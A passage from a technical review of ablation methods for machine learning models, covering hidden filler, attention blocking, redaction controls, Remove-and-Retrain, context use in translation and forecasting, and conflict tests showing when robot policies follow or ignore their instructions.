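a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))

Here s* is the score of the evidence, and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. Hiding the filler removes terms from the denominator, so if the scores stayed the same, the evidence would get a larger share. Yet accuracy fell by about half. Liu's explanation is that hiding tokens while preserving positions leaves a long gap in the numbering, and such gaps never occur in training. This distribution shift caused the drop in accuracy, so the drop does not measure the effect of length.

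The argument is convincing for retrieval by this model. Du and colleagues themselves link the losses they report to a positional bias that models acquire in training, so the two papers disagree more about whether to call this an effect of length than about the mechanism.

The evidence on reasoning is weaker. Liu reproduced the loss from hidden filler on MMLU, where Qwen2.5-7B lost between 11.3 and 17.7 points with 7,500 or more hidden tokens, but did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. At that length, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text and 53.9% with the same text hidden. It scored 36.0% with visible blank spaces, which did the most harm even though they look like the most neutral filler. Llama's accuracy on MMLU also fell with the essays that Du and colleagues used, which were visible text with normal positions. Length may therefore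 still harm reasoning. To test this, an experimenter could run the same reasoning problems with 30,000 tokens of several kinds of visible neutral text.

Liu's retrieval results also come from one artificial task and from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and only Qwen2.5-1.5B was tested with visible neutral filler at 32,000 tokens. Results varied even among these small models. OLMo-2-1B fell to 0.91 accuracy with only 2,048 tokens of neutral filler, and hiding the filler reduced Qwen2.5-0.5B's performance much less than that of the larger Qwen2.5 model.

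Liu's low scores for long inputs with competing statements do not show that the model failed to use information, because nothing in the text indicated which statement was right. Liu drew the subjects of these statements at random from 51 nouns, so an input of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 statements that gave the river some other code. In shorter inputs, Liu could separate statements that contradicted the river's code from those that only shared its format. Accuracy was 0.97–1.00 when no other statement was about the river and 0.25–0.52 when at least one was, so sharing the format did little harm, at least up to 2,048 tokens. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so Liu could not measure the effect of format alone at those lengths.

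The design can still separate the effect of input length from the effect of competing text, which a comparison of full text with gold evidence cannot do. The experimenter keeps the input length and the position of the evidence fixed and changes only the surrounding text. The competing text should resemble the evidence without contradicting it, so that the experiment measures distraction rather than ambiguity.

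### Removal that comes too late

Blocking attention to an image or passage can also fail to remove its information. A language model stores internal states for each token and uses them to compute the states of later tokens. Once those later states contain the information, blocking attention to the original tokens may have no effect.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked access to images at different points in processing. One of their tasks was to count the objects of a given colour in an artificial scene. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered directly, blocking the answer tokens' access to the image did not lower accuracy. Blocking the question tokens' access did, unless the block began only in the late layers. The model therefore used the image, but had already extracted the information it needed before it began to answer. An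 experimenter who blocked the image only during the answer might have wrongly concluded that the model ignored it.

The results were different when the model reasoned in writing before answering. Blocking the image at the start of the reasoning lowered accuracy, but blocking it after 64 tokens had little effect. In a harder version, the model had to find a quarter of the scene and then count objects there. Blocking the image lowered accuracy if the model had not yet written down the colours it needed. Once it had, blocking the image caused no visible loss, because the model could also get the answer from the written colours.

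Image information had another indirect route besides written text. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of a response and had the model continue from them twice, once when the question's tokens could read the image and once when they could not. Blocking the image from the 65th token onwards lowered the score by 6 points in the first case and 14 in the second. When the model had written the first 64 tokens while the question's tokens could not read the image, the drops were 16 and 36 points. The first 64 tokens were identical within each pair, so the question's tokens had probably passed on something that the words did not contain. Osaka and colleagues warn that, because of such routes, an unchanged score does not show that the image information is absent or unused.

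The same thing happens with text. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions about causes and effects in a passage. The experiment blocked attention from the answer options to the relevant evidence, either in layers 1 to 24 or from layer 25 to the end. On questions about causes stated in the passage, blocking it in layers 1 to 24 lowered accuracy from 0.827 to 0.579, but blocking it in the later layers had no effect on accuracy.

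On questions about hypothetical changes to the story, even the early block had little effect, and the researchers conclude that the model relies on its own knowledge for these questions instead of the passage. The test doesn't establish this, because it blocked only the path from the evidence to the options. The evidence could still have reached the answer through other tokens, such as those of the question. To rule this out, the researchers would have to remove the evidence before the model reads it, or block every later token from reading it in every layer.

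### Removal that adds information

Removing information can also give the model a clue. If an experimenter blacks out the blue banana along its outline, the colour is gone, but the shape of the hole still shows that the object was a banana. A black rectangle would hide the shape but still show where the important object is. Similarly, hiding every passage except the relevant one shows the model which passage to use.

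This problem complicates an experiment in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026). Marincat trained small systems of four modules that pass messages along a chain to carry out arithmetic operations in order. In some systems, each module could read only its own instruction, and in others it could read everyone's. On new sequences of three operations, the restricted systems had a median accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.08 for the unrestricted ones. But the restriction also shows each module which instruction is its own, so the difference may not be because seeing the other instructions does harm, perhaps by allowing shortcuts that work only on familiar sequences.

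Marincat tried two controls. The first labelled every instruction "mine" or "other" to give the unrestricted modules the same clue. None of the 12 unrestricted systems learned to follow the labels, so this control could not show whether the clue mattered. The second replaced the other modules' instructions with irrelevant text of the same length. Seven of the 12 systems learned to handle new sequences, but the only real instruction may have stood out among the filler. Marincat does not determine the cause. These systems were trained with the restriction in place, but such a clue could also help a model that is already trained.

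### Making the removal trustworthy

The safest way to remove information is to change it and as little else as possible. Karim and colleagues call their version structure-preserving evidence ablation. If a prompt contains the line `KEY1 = [apple]`, they change it to `KEY1 = [REDACTED]`. They keep the layout, question, possible answers and competing values the same, and preserve length and distance as far as practical.

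They acknowledge that "[REDACTED]" is not neutral, because it signals that evidence is missing. It usually lowers the probability of the right answer by making the model more likely to say that it is unsure. They describe this as conservative, because their audit then requires more evidence before accepting an answer. But an experimenter who wants to know how much the evidence mattered will tend to overestimate its importance, because the placeholder itself lowers the score.

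No single replacement is correct, so they propose a small family of them, such as deleting the span, writing a placeholder over it and masking it at the same length. The experimenter then reports the lowest and highest results. Suppose that a model gives the right answer probability 0.90 with the evidence, and these probabilities (invented here) without it:

| Replacement | Probability without the evidence | Effect of the evidence (log-odds) |
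|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.25 | 3.3 |
| Same-length mask | 0.15 | 3.9 |
| "[REDACTED]" | 0.05 | 5.1 |

The evidence helped under all three replacements, with an effect between 3.3 and 5.1. If the range had included zero, the conclusion would have depended on the replacement, and the experimenter would need to report that. The range covers only the replacements tested, so they should differ in kind, since three placeholders that differ only in wording could share the same bias.

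*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) follows this practice for the internal components of GPT-2 small. With a standard method that removes one component at a time, the score was 0.60 when the replacement was zero, 0.75 when it was the mean, and between the two for two kinds of random value. The paper also describes drawing each random value once and using it in both of the conditions being compared, which is a useful precaution because a difference between the conditions could otherwise come from the draw.

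The experimenter also needs a control that removes something irrelevant in the same way. If redacting the key sentence lowers the score by 20 points and redacting an equally long irrelevant sentence lowers it by 8, only about 12 points can be attributed to the information in the key sentence. Osaka and colleagues ran a control of this kind when they replaced the stored states of an image with those of an altered version. Changing the colours of the objects to be counted moved the answers towards the new count, as long as the model had not yet written the colours down. Changing an object elsewhere in the scene caused no clear loss of accuracy.

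The hidden-filler experiment by Du and colleagues can also serve as such a control. They hid only irrelevant text, and accuracy fell by as much as 50 points. Without a control, a researcher who hid a relevant passage of that length in the same way could easily blame the whole loss on missing evidence.

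## Decide whether to retrain the model without the input

After choosing how to remove an input, an experimenter can run the existing model without it or train a new model that never receives it. The first method, a *fixed-model ablation*, shows how much the existing model depends on the input. The second, a *retrained ablation*, shows how much the input adds to what a model could learn from the other inputs. The two methods can give opposite results for the same input.

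Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define both ideas formally in *Null importance*. A trained model f does not depend on input j if some function g of the other inputs always gives the same output, so that f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ). The usable information (from the first section) that input j adds to the other inputs is the increase in the best achievable loss when models have to do without j.

*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) draws the same distinction and calls the question about the retrained model more practically relevant. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether a measurement is worth collecting. The question about the fixed model matters more for explaining a wrong answer that model has already given, because the retrained model did not give that answer.

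### Two identical cues

In an invented example, a model must answer yes or no, and each is right half the time. It receives two cues, and both always match the right answer. A cue is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the experimenter removes it by setting it to 0. Model A reads only the first cue. Model B adds the two cues and answers according to the sign of the sum. Both models guess if they have nothing to go on. These are the percentages of correct answers:

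| Missing cue | Model A | Model B | Newly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without the first cue, model A can only guess, but a new model trained without that cue performs just as well as before because it learns to use the second. Retraining gives the same results whether the original model was A or B, so it cannot show that A fails whenever the first cue is missing. Model B still works when either cue is removed and fails only when both are missing. An experimenter who removed only one cue at a time from B would wrongly conclude that it used neither.

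The information in the two cues splits as follows:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₂;Y) + I(X₁;Y|X₂) = 1 + 0

Either cue alone supplies the whole bit, so neither adds anything to the other, even though the pair carries one bit. An experimenter therefore has to remove redundant inputs together as well as separately, with or without retraining. If the photograph of the blue banana has a caption that mentions the colour, one of the runs should leave out both the photograph and the caption.

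Removing inputs one at a time can also overstate how much information they carry together. In the example of the two switches from the first section, each switch adds a full bit once the other is known, so the separate contributions add up to two bits, although the pair carries only one.

Most real inputs overlap only partly. *TempShap* (2026) tests two equally noisy copies of one signal. When they are removed one at a time, their measured contributions add up to only about half of the pair's joint value. This shortfall disappears when the inputs are not redundant.

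Raskutti and colleagues describe another kind of model, which predicts a number by averaging two identical inputs. If both inputs are 2, it predicts 2, but if the experimenter sets one to 0, it predicts 1. The model depends on both inputs even though either would be enough. The two inputs never differed in training, so the wrong prediction is also an effect of distribution shift.

### Remove and Retrain

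Retrained ablation became well known through a method for checking explanations of image classifiers. Many techniques score each pixel by its importance to a model's answer. To test such scores, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed Remove and Retrain, or ROAR:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their estimated importance.
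2. Replace a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

If the scores are good, accuracy should fall faster than when the pixels are chosen at random. Three popular scoring techniques did no better than random choice, and often worse. Two others, which combine many noisy estimates, did much better.

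The random condition gave the most useful result for input ablation in general. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a standard classifier was right 76.68% of the time. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with it. So at least 63 of the 76 points lost by the fixed model were not due to a lack of information in the remaining pixels. The fixed model depended on a full set of pixels, but a researcher who used its drop in accuracy to measure the missing information would have greatly overestimated how much was missing.

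According to Hooker and colleagues, if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. This seems right, because if the original model had ignored those pixels, a new model could have learned the same function from the remaining pixels and scored as well. The argument assumes that an input can help only through its content, which is not true in some of the translation experiments below.

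If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were uninformative to the model or the remaining pixels held the same information. Hooker and colleagues test for redundancy by removing larger and larger shares of the pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. They demonstrate this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carry information about the label. When they removed the uninformative inputs first, retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone, but the model that was not retrained got worse quickly.

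They count the fixed model's result as a mistake by the test, but all 16 inputs in their data share a strong source of noise. A model can use the 12 "uninformative" inputs to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four, so the fixed model probably did depend on those 12. A new model could learn to manage without them, so both results can be correct.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, object that a retrained model can use information that the original never learned to use. They also criticise the ranking, because scoring techniques give a negative score to a feature that favours a competing label. Removing the highest scores first leaves such features in place, and a new model can learn to use them for the correct label. Unchanged accuracy after retraining therefore does not show that the original model did not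 need the removed pixels.

Retraining also makes it easier for a model to exploit the shape of the gap, such as the banana-shaped hole in the previous section. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that this prevents ROAR from measuring how much information the removal destroyed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) addresses this by separating the information in the pixel values from the information in the mask.

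### Shuffled and deleted context in language models

O'Connor and Andreas used retraining to find out which features of earlier text help a language model predict the next word. They trained small models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. One model received the 512 tokens before the ordinary context intact, one did not receive them, and others received them after some alteration f, such as shuffling. The *ablated information* is the share of the benefit from the extra text that the alteration removes:

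A(f) = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

Each L is the average loss on held-out text of a model trained for that condition. A(f) is 0 if the alteration removed nothing useful and 1 if the altered text was no better than no extra text. For example, with invented losses of 3.50 without the extra text, 3.40 with it and 3.42 with the altered version, A(f) is 0.2. A(f) is one minus the recovered fraction from the earlier section, with a separately trained model for each score.

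"Mid-range" below covers predictions in the 256 tokens just after the altered text, and "long-range" covers the next 256. The figures are percentages of usable information removed:

| Alteration | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41 | 84 |
| Shuffle the order of three-word groups | 31 | 50 |
| Shuffle words within each three-word group | 14 | 41 |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17 | 14 |
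| Keep only names and quantities | 39 | 31 |
| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens of the article | 55 | 69 |

Local word order mattered more than the order of sentences. Text on the same topic was a poor substitute for the right text, so the extra context did more than indicate the topic. In the mid-range condition, keeping only nouns removed 20% of the usable information, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. O'Connor and Andreas state in their summary that shuffling within sentences and keeping only nouns remove less than 15% at both ranges. Their detailed results do not fully support this, because fully shuffling the words within sentences removed 55% at long range.

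In the long-range condition, keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs gave better predictions than the full text. Deleting words cannot add information, so the improvement must have another cause. O'Connor and Andreas suggest that the shorter context made the models less prone to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training text that do not recur elsewhere. A retrained ablation compares the models that training produced, whereas the definition of usable information compares the best possible ones.

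They also altered the text only at evaluation, using a model trained on normal text with some of the early context blanked out. Shuffling inside or among three-word groups did fairly little harm, at least at mid-range. Deleting classes of words did much more harm than when models were trained on the altered text. The retrained results show that a model can learn to predict almost as well without words such as "the" and "of", but a researcher who saw only the evaluation-only results might conclude that these words carry a lot of information from far back in a text.

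### One model for both conditions

Translation researchers found a way to avoid most of the distribution shift without training a separate model for each condition. Translating a sentence can require information from earlier ones. To translate "It makes life hard for us" into German, for example, a system needs to know what "it" refers to. If the previous sentence was about a lie, the pronoun should be "sie", because the German word for "lie" is feminine.

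Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, introduced *conditional cross-mutual information* (CXMI) to measure how much a system uses such context:

CXMI = H_q(Y|X) − H_q(Y|X,C) ≈ (1/N) Σ log [q(yᵢ|xᵢ,Cᵢ) / q(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

X is the sentence to translate, C is the context, Y is the reference translation and q is the model. H_q is the model's average loss on the reference. A positive value means the context made the reference translations more probable, and a negative value means less probable.

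CXMI's two terms could come from separate models, one trained with context and one without, but any differences in the models' random starting values or training would also affect the score. Fernandes and colleagues instead trained one model with a varying number of context sentences, up to four, so that it could translate with or without them. CXMI is therefore a fixed-model ablation on a model for which missing context is normal. It still measures only what this model does, and a model trained only without context might translate isolated sentences better.

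The first context sentence brought the largest gain, and further ones added little or reduced it. The models used previous sentences in the target language (the translations so far) more than those in the source language. A larger model, first trained on about 82 million English–German sentence pairs, barely used the source context. An average can hide a few words that depend heavily on context, so *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) computes the same log ratio for single words. High values occurred for pronouns, levels of politeness and verb forms, among other things.

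Fernandes and colleagues then tried to make their models use the context more. During training, they replaced random words of the current sentence with a placeholder, which made the context relatively more reliable. This *word dropout* increased CXMI at every context size, even though they turned it off for testing. For a model that received one previous sentence in each language, dropping 10% of the words raised accuracy on a test of German pronouns from 61.1% to 66.0%. For the larger pretrained model, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

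Word dropout also improved general translation quality. The usual measure is BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. For the smaller model, word dropout raised BLEU from 26.85 to 27.72 with context and from 26.36 to 27.26 without it. The gains are nearly the same, so they probably came from better training on the current sentence rather than from the context.

### Random text in place of the context

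A model may do better with an input for reasons other than the input's content. To check, the experimenter can replace the content with random text and keep everything else the same. If the gain remains, it does not come from the content.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, ran this control on translation systems with a separate component, or encoder, for the previous sentence. They trained some systems with the real previous sentence, some with random words and some with one fixed sentence. Each cell gives the BLEU score with weak and then strong dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training:

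| Context in training and testing | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0, 19.7 | 28.9, 30.2 |
| Real previous sentence | 19.4, 20.0 | 29.7, 31.0 |
| Random words | 19.5, 20.3 | 29.9, 30.7 |
| One fixed sentence | 19.5, 20.3 | 29.3, 30.8 |

Random words helped about as much as the real sentence. The English–German system trained with real context still scored 31.0 when Li and colleagues switched off its context encoder at test time. Ablating the fixed model therefore had no effect, even though it scored 0.8 higher than a system trained without context. This is the exception to the argument about ROAR, because the extra input improved training but the finished model didn't need it.

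Li and colleagues conclude that the context encoder acts as a noise generator that prevents overfitting. Their evidence is that adding random noise worked as well as context, and that the Chinese–English gain shrank from 1.4 to 0.3 with stronger dropout. But the English–German gain stayed at 0.8, and a fixed sentence seems an unlikely source of noise. Another possible cause is the second stage of training that the context systems had. Without that stage or a similar aid, the English–German system with context scored 28.5, below the 28.9 of the system without it. *A Case Study on Context Encoding* (2023) also found good pronoun translation with random context, but doubts that the encoder generates noise. The control shows that the gain did not come from the content of the context, but it does not identify the actual cause.

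Applying the control only at test time changes what its result means. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) tests trained systems with the correct context, random tokens or no context. An English–German system that reads the context and the current sentence as one text scored 23.3 BLEU with the correct context, 20.2 with random tokens and 23.4 with no context. A system with separate encoders scored 23.7 in all three cases.

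The gap between 23.3 and 20.2 shows that the first system reads the context. The researchers also take it as a sign that the system uses the correct context, but the score without context suggests that the nonsense caused the whole loss. Their pronoun test gives better evidence, because five sentences of context raised that system's accuracy from 45% to 58% and left the other system's at 43%. The improvement did not show up in BLEU, probably because few words in ordinary text depend on earlier sentences.

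Fluent sentences from another document are a milder replacement than random tokens. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) tests large language models with both. According to the survey *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), the effects of wrong context on such models are easier to see in tests aimed at specific difficulties than in general translation scores.

### Does the text help a forecast?

In *Semantics or Structure?*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied the same control to three forecasting systems that combine a series of numbers with written reports, using a benchmark with nine subject areas. They removed the reports or replaced them with a constant phrase, reports from other dates or reports on another subject. They fine-tuned two of the systems, MM-TSFlib and TATS, on the altered input and ran the third, Aurora, with its weights fixed. None of these changes shifted the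 average error of any system by more than 0.16%.

Yet turning off the text component raised the error by 1.9% for MM-TSFlib and 7.5% for TATS, because this also turned off a column of numerical forecasts that came with the text. Earlier work relied on this standard comparison and so credited the text with the column's contribution. Setting only the column to zero raised MM-TSFlib's error by 1.5%, close to the full 1.9%. It raised TATS's error by 20%, but that figure is inflated because the column makes up half of the forecast, and setting it to zero shrinks the result. Aurora does not read the column, and its error was the same with and without the text component.

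These results alone do not show that the systems failed to use useful information. The benchmark's reports produced nearly identical internal representations from one date to the next, so they may have contained little to learn. But Sridhar and colleagues also tried text that stated the future values outright, including in the training data for the two fine-tuned systems. The error still changed by at most 0.14%, so the systems failed to use the answer even when it was in the input. They process the text with older language models whose weights stay fixed, and these may represent numbers too poorly for the rest of the system to use.

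Other forecasting systems do seem to use the content of their text inputs. *Fidel-TS* (2025) reports that text from random dates did about as badly as no text, and both did clearly worse than the right text. In *TAC-Time* (2026), assigning texts to the wrong dates raised the error on environmental data from 0.205 to 0.260.

### Cost, chance and models too large to retrain

Retraining takes at least one training run for every input removed, and usually several. O'Connor and Andreas needed roughly 100 runs. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered versions of their three datasets and trained five models on each, for a total of 2,700 runs. Testing for redundancy takes even more runs. Removing ten inputs one at a time takes ten runs, but removing every combination of them takes 1,023, so in practice the experimenter has to guess which inputs overlap.

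Repeated runs matter because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. The five ImageNet models trained with 90% of the pixels removed had an average accuracy of 63.53%, with a reported spread of 0.13, so the fall from 76.68% was clearly not due to chance. O'Connor and Andreas averaged only two runs per condition, and their effects were much smaller. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 4%. This is a drop of about 0.04 in the average loss, so a tenth of the benefit is only 0.004.

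A fixed-model ablation avoids this noise because it uses the same weights in both conditions, but its result may not hold for the next model. In the two-cue example, whether training produces model A or model B could depend on chance. Retraining can also change which features a model learns. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves that, in a simple setting, deleting a tiny share of the training examples can make a retrained model learn features that the original never had. Although this result concerns deleted examples rather than deleted inputs, it is another reason not to treat a retrained model as the old one minus some information.

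Anyone about to train a model can leave out inputs at random during training, as Fernandes and colleagues did. For an existing model with open weights, a short round of fine-tuning on altered inputs can substitute for full retraining and takes less compute. Cai and colleagues suggest updating only the final layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, which is about 100 times faster. The result also stays closer to the original model because the other layers don't change.

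With a closed model, only a fixed-model ablation is possible. This may be less of a problem for text than it was for ImageNet, because a question without a document is an ordinary prompt for a large language model. The experimenter can vary the replacement and add an irrelevant-removal control, as in the previous section. Training a smaller open model without the input can show how well a model does with only the remaining inputs, as the text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions did, but not what the closed model relies on.

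## Replace the information with something that points to a different answer

Removing an input can make it look unused if another input carries the same information, and the experimenter has to guess which inputs overlap in order to remove both. A *conflict test* relies less on that guess. The experimenter changes one input so that it points to a different answer and leaves the others in place. If the output follows the change, the model uses that input, even if the others still carry the original information.

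The two cues from the previous section always agree in training. Model B adds them and answers according to the sign of the sum. A new model, C, does the same but gives the first cue twice the weight.

| Test | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| First cue removed: right answers | 100% | 100% |
| Second cue removed: right answers | 100% | 100% |
| First cue reversed: answers that follow it | 50% | 100% |
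| Second cue reversed: answers that follow it | 50% | 0% |

As before, removing one cue at a time makes both cues seem unused. When one cue is reversed instead, model B answers at chance because the two cues cancel out, so B must use both. Model C follows the first cue whichever cue is reversed.

C relies on the second cue whenever the first is missing, so the 0% does not mean that C ignores it. A changed answer shows that a model uses the changed input, but a model may also use that input and keep its answer because something else outweighed it. For example, a model that takes a majority vote among three copies of a fact would keep its answer when an experimenter reverses one of them.

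### Robots that seemed to ignore their instructions

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. Its four suites, Goal, Object, Spatial and Long, have ten tasks each.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the policy OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. They also changed both the instruction and the success criterion to another object in the scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object. They concluded that such models tend to ignore instructions completely.

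In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked what the instruction adds in each suite. In Goal, all ten tasks use the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In Object, each target appears with a different set of other objects, so the layout is enough to identify the task. The Spatial tasks share one goal and differ only in where objects start, so the instruction is redundant.

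Xie and Alanwar kept the starting scene fixed and gave the policy the instruction for another task that was possible in that scene. They also degraded the instruction in steps, from a paraphrase down to random letters and an empty string. A program recorded which task the robot completed first, whether or not it was the intended one. Spatial has no valid swaps, because all its tasks have the same goal. These are the percentages of episodes in which the robot completed the intended task:

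| Policy | Suite | Swapped instruction | Unreadable or empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on one suite | Goal | 97 | 10–13 |
| | Object | 0–1 | 97–100 |
| | Spatial | – | 61–64 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four | Goal | 98 | 10 |
| | Object | 0 | 100 |
| | Spatial | – | 82–86 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97 | 7–12 |
| | Object | 28 | 62–72 |
| | Spatial | – | 76–79 |

On Goal, both policies follow the swapped instruction almost every time. When the instruction is unreadable, they carry out one default task, such as turning on the stove, which is correct in about one in ten episodes. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT chooses its task from the layout, even when the instruction names another object in view. The version trained on all four suites behaves the same way, so a single network can follow instructions in one kind of scene and ignore them in another.

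π0.5 is a different case. After a swap on Object, it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The instruction clearly affects this policy, but not enough to control it.

*DERAIL* (November 2026) added results for five policies. The researchers replaced every instruction with "remain still" and counted how often the robot completed the original task anyway. With normal instructions, the reported average success rates for these policies are between 94% and 99%.

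| Policy | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 | 58.4 | 77.4 | 9.2 |
| π0.5 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 12.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 58.0 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 9.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 86.6 | 40.0 | 53.2 | 4.2 |
| π0 | 30.2 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Success in this table is lowest on Goal for every policy, as Xie and Alanwar's account predicts. On Object, the researchers saw many failed episodes in which the robot carried out a different task from the original. When they replaced the camera images with a plain colour, π0.5 still scored a success in 7.4% of Goal episodes, because the arm kept drifting into the stove's knob. An experimenter should therefore record what the robot did as well as whether it succeeded.

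### Which claims survive

For the Object suite, the evidence still supports the claim that OpenVLA-OFT ignores the instruction, since empty, scrambled and swapped instructions all lead to the same result. But the swaps show only that the model follows the layout when the layout and the instruction conflict. A scene whose layout fits several tasks would show whether the instruction still has any effect.

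The results on Goal contradict the general claim that these models tend to ignore language completely. Fei and colleagues also tested Goal, but they report a significant drop from an empty instruction only on Long, which they attribute to the greater need for guidance in long tasks. Xie and Alanwar read the same study as showing the drop on Goal, and in *DERAIL* OpenVLA-OFT kept 77.4% on Long and only 9.2% on Goal. The explanation about long tasks is therefore doubtful.

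Averaging results over suites has helped the general claim spread. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Fei and colleagues as evidence of pervasive "instruction blindness". In its own tests, an empty instruction lowered π0.5's average success from about 95% to 50%, and π0's from 94% to 25%. Drops that large are hard to reconcile with blindness. The average also hides important differences between suites. *DERAIL*'s similar average for π0.5, 55.6%, combines 12.8% on Goal with 67–76% on the other suites.

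A policy that follows instructions at the start of a task may stop doing so later. *DERAIL* tested this by starting a robot on one Goal task and then giving it the instruction for another, for all 90 ordered pairs of tasks. When the instruction changed after 10 steps, π0.5 completed the new task 90.0% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 41.1%. When it changed after 25 steps, the figures fell to 34.4% and 12.2%. At the start of an episode, only the instruction identifies the task. Once the gripper is close to a bowl, the picture also suggests the task, which makes the instruction redundant, because in training the next step from there was nearly always to grasp the bowl.

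To find out which part of the camera images mattered, researchers took OpenVLA-OFT partway to the bowl and changed the instruction to "remain still". The model still lifted the bowl in all 20 runs. It lifted the bowl in 17 of 20 runs when they hid everything except the robot and the bowl, but never when they froze the images at the start of the episode.

Late switches may also fail because the arm starts from an awkward position. But the researchers then compared the movements the policy proposed under the new instruction with those it proposed under competing ones, and corrected its movements by exaggerating the difference. In a second simulator, this raised π0.5's post-switch success rate from 5.8% to 54.6%. So in many of the failures, the robot could physically have done the new task, and the instruction was already moving the policy's output in a useful direction. In a test that recorded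 only task completion, this underuse would have been classed as no use.

Redundancy in the training data does not determine which cue a policy will learn, either. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned a policy on Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each task, so the square alone identified the task. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task that the square indicated only 7–8% of the time. They attribute this to the base model's existing ability to use instructions, which fitted the data well enough that the policy never had to learn to use the square.

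### Swapping one half of a text pair

The hypothesis-only classifiers described earlier left open whether models trained on the full input take the shortcuts in a dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* introduced a conflict test for this, the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test:

1. Run the model on pairs such as a premise and a hypothesis, and keep those where it finds a relation, such as entailment or contradiction.
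2. Replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The two sentences should now be unrelated, so the right label is "neutral".
3. Count how often the model's prediction changes. Repeat with five random premises for each example and average the results.

The score is the percentage of predictions that change. A model that relies on the hypothesis alone will score near zero, because the hypothesis is the same as before.

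The share of predictions that changed depended heavily on the dataset. Fine-tuned models changed 97–100% of their predictions on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only 47–82% on MNLI, a larger one. Models trained on three reading-comprehension datasets changed more than 95%. Partial-input baselines beat always guessing the most common answer by 32 to 71 points on those three datasets, but by only 20 to 30 points on MNLI. So strong shortcuts in the data did not imply that models relied on them. Models relied on shortcuts most on MNLI, where the shortcuts were weaker than in the reading-comprehension datasets.

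Higher accuracy did not mean that GPT-3 relied more on the premise. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its predictions on MNLI. With three sets of examples, its accuracy rose but the share of changed predictions fell to 62.0%. The paper suggests that GPT-3 may have memorised the benchmark's labels.

High scores should be interpreted with caution because a model can score well just by checking for shared words. A random premise usually has few words in common with the hypothesis. This may explain part of the result for reading comprehension, where a question about a character in one film can be paired with the plot of another. The test also leaves out pairs that the model first classified as neutral, so it cannot show whether the model ignores the premise in those cases.

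A model may score low because some swaps leave the right answer unchanged. The researchers checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset by hand and dropped SNLI because "neutral" was right for only 70% of its pairs. SNLI's sentences come from photo captions, and two captions about a man can contradict each other. For questions about images, a model called BLIP changed 65.1% of its answers when the image was swapped and 89.6% when the question was swapped. The paper concludes that BLIP attends more to images than to text, but its own metric shows the opposite. Part of the gap may arise because the old answer was still right for 4 of 25 swapped images and for none of 25 swapped questions.

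### Swapping an object in a picture

Lan and colleagues, whose image-removal results appear earlier, also replaced individual objects. They took pictures that contain the object named in the question, such as a baseball glove, and had an image generator put an unrelated object in its place. The question stayed the same, so the right answer changed from "yes" to "no". They also tried blacking out the object along its outline or with a box. These are the percentages of "yes" answers:

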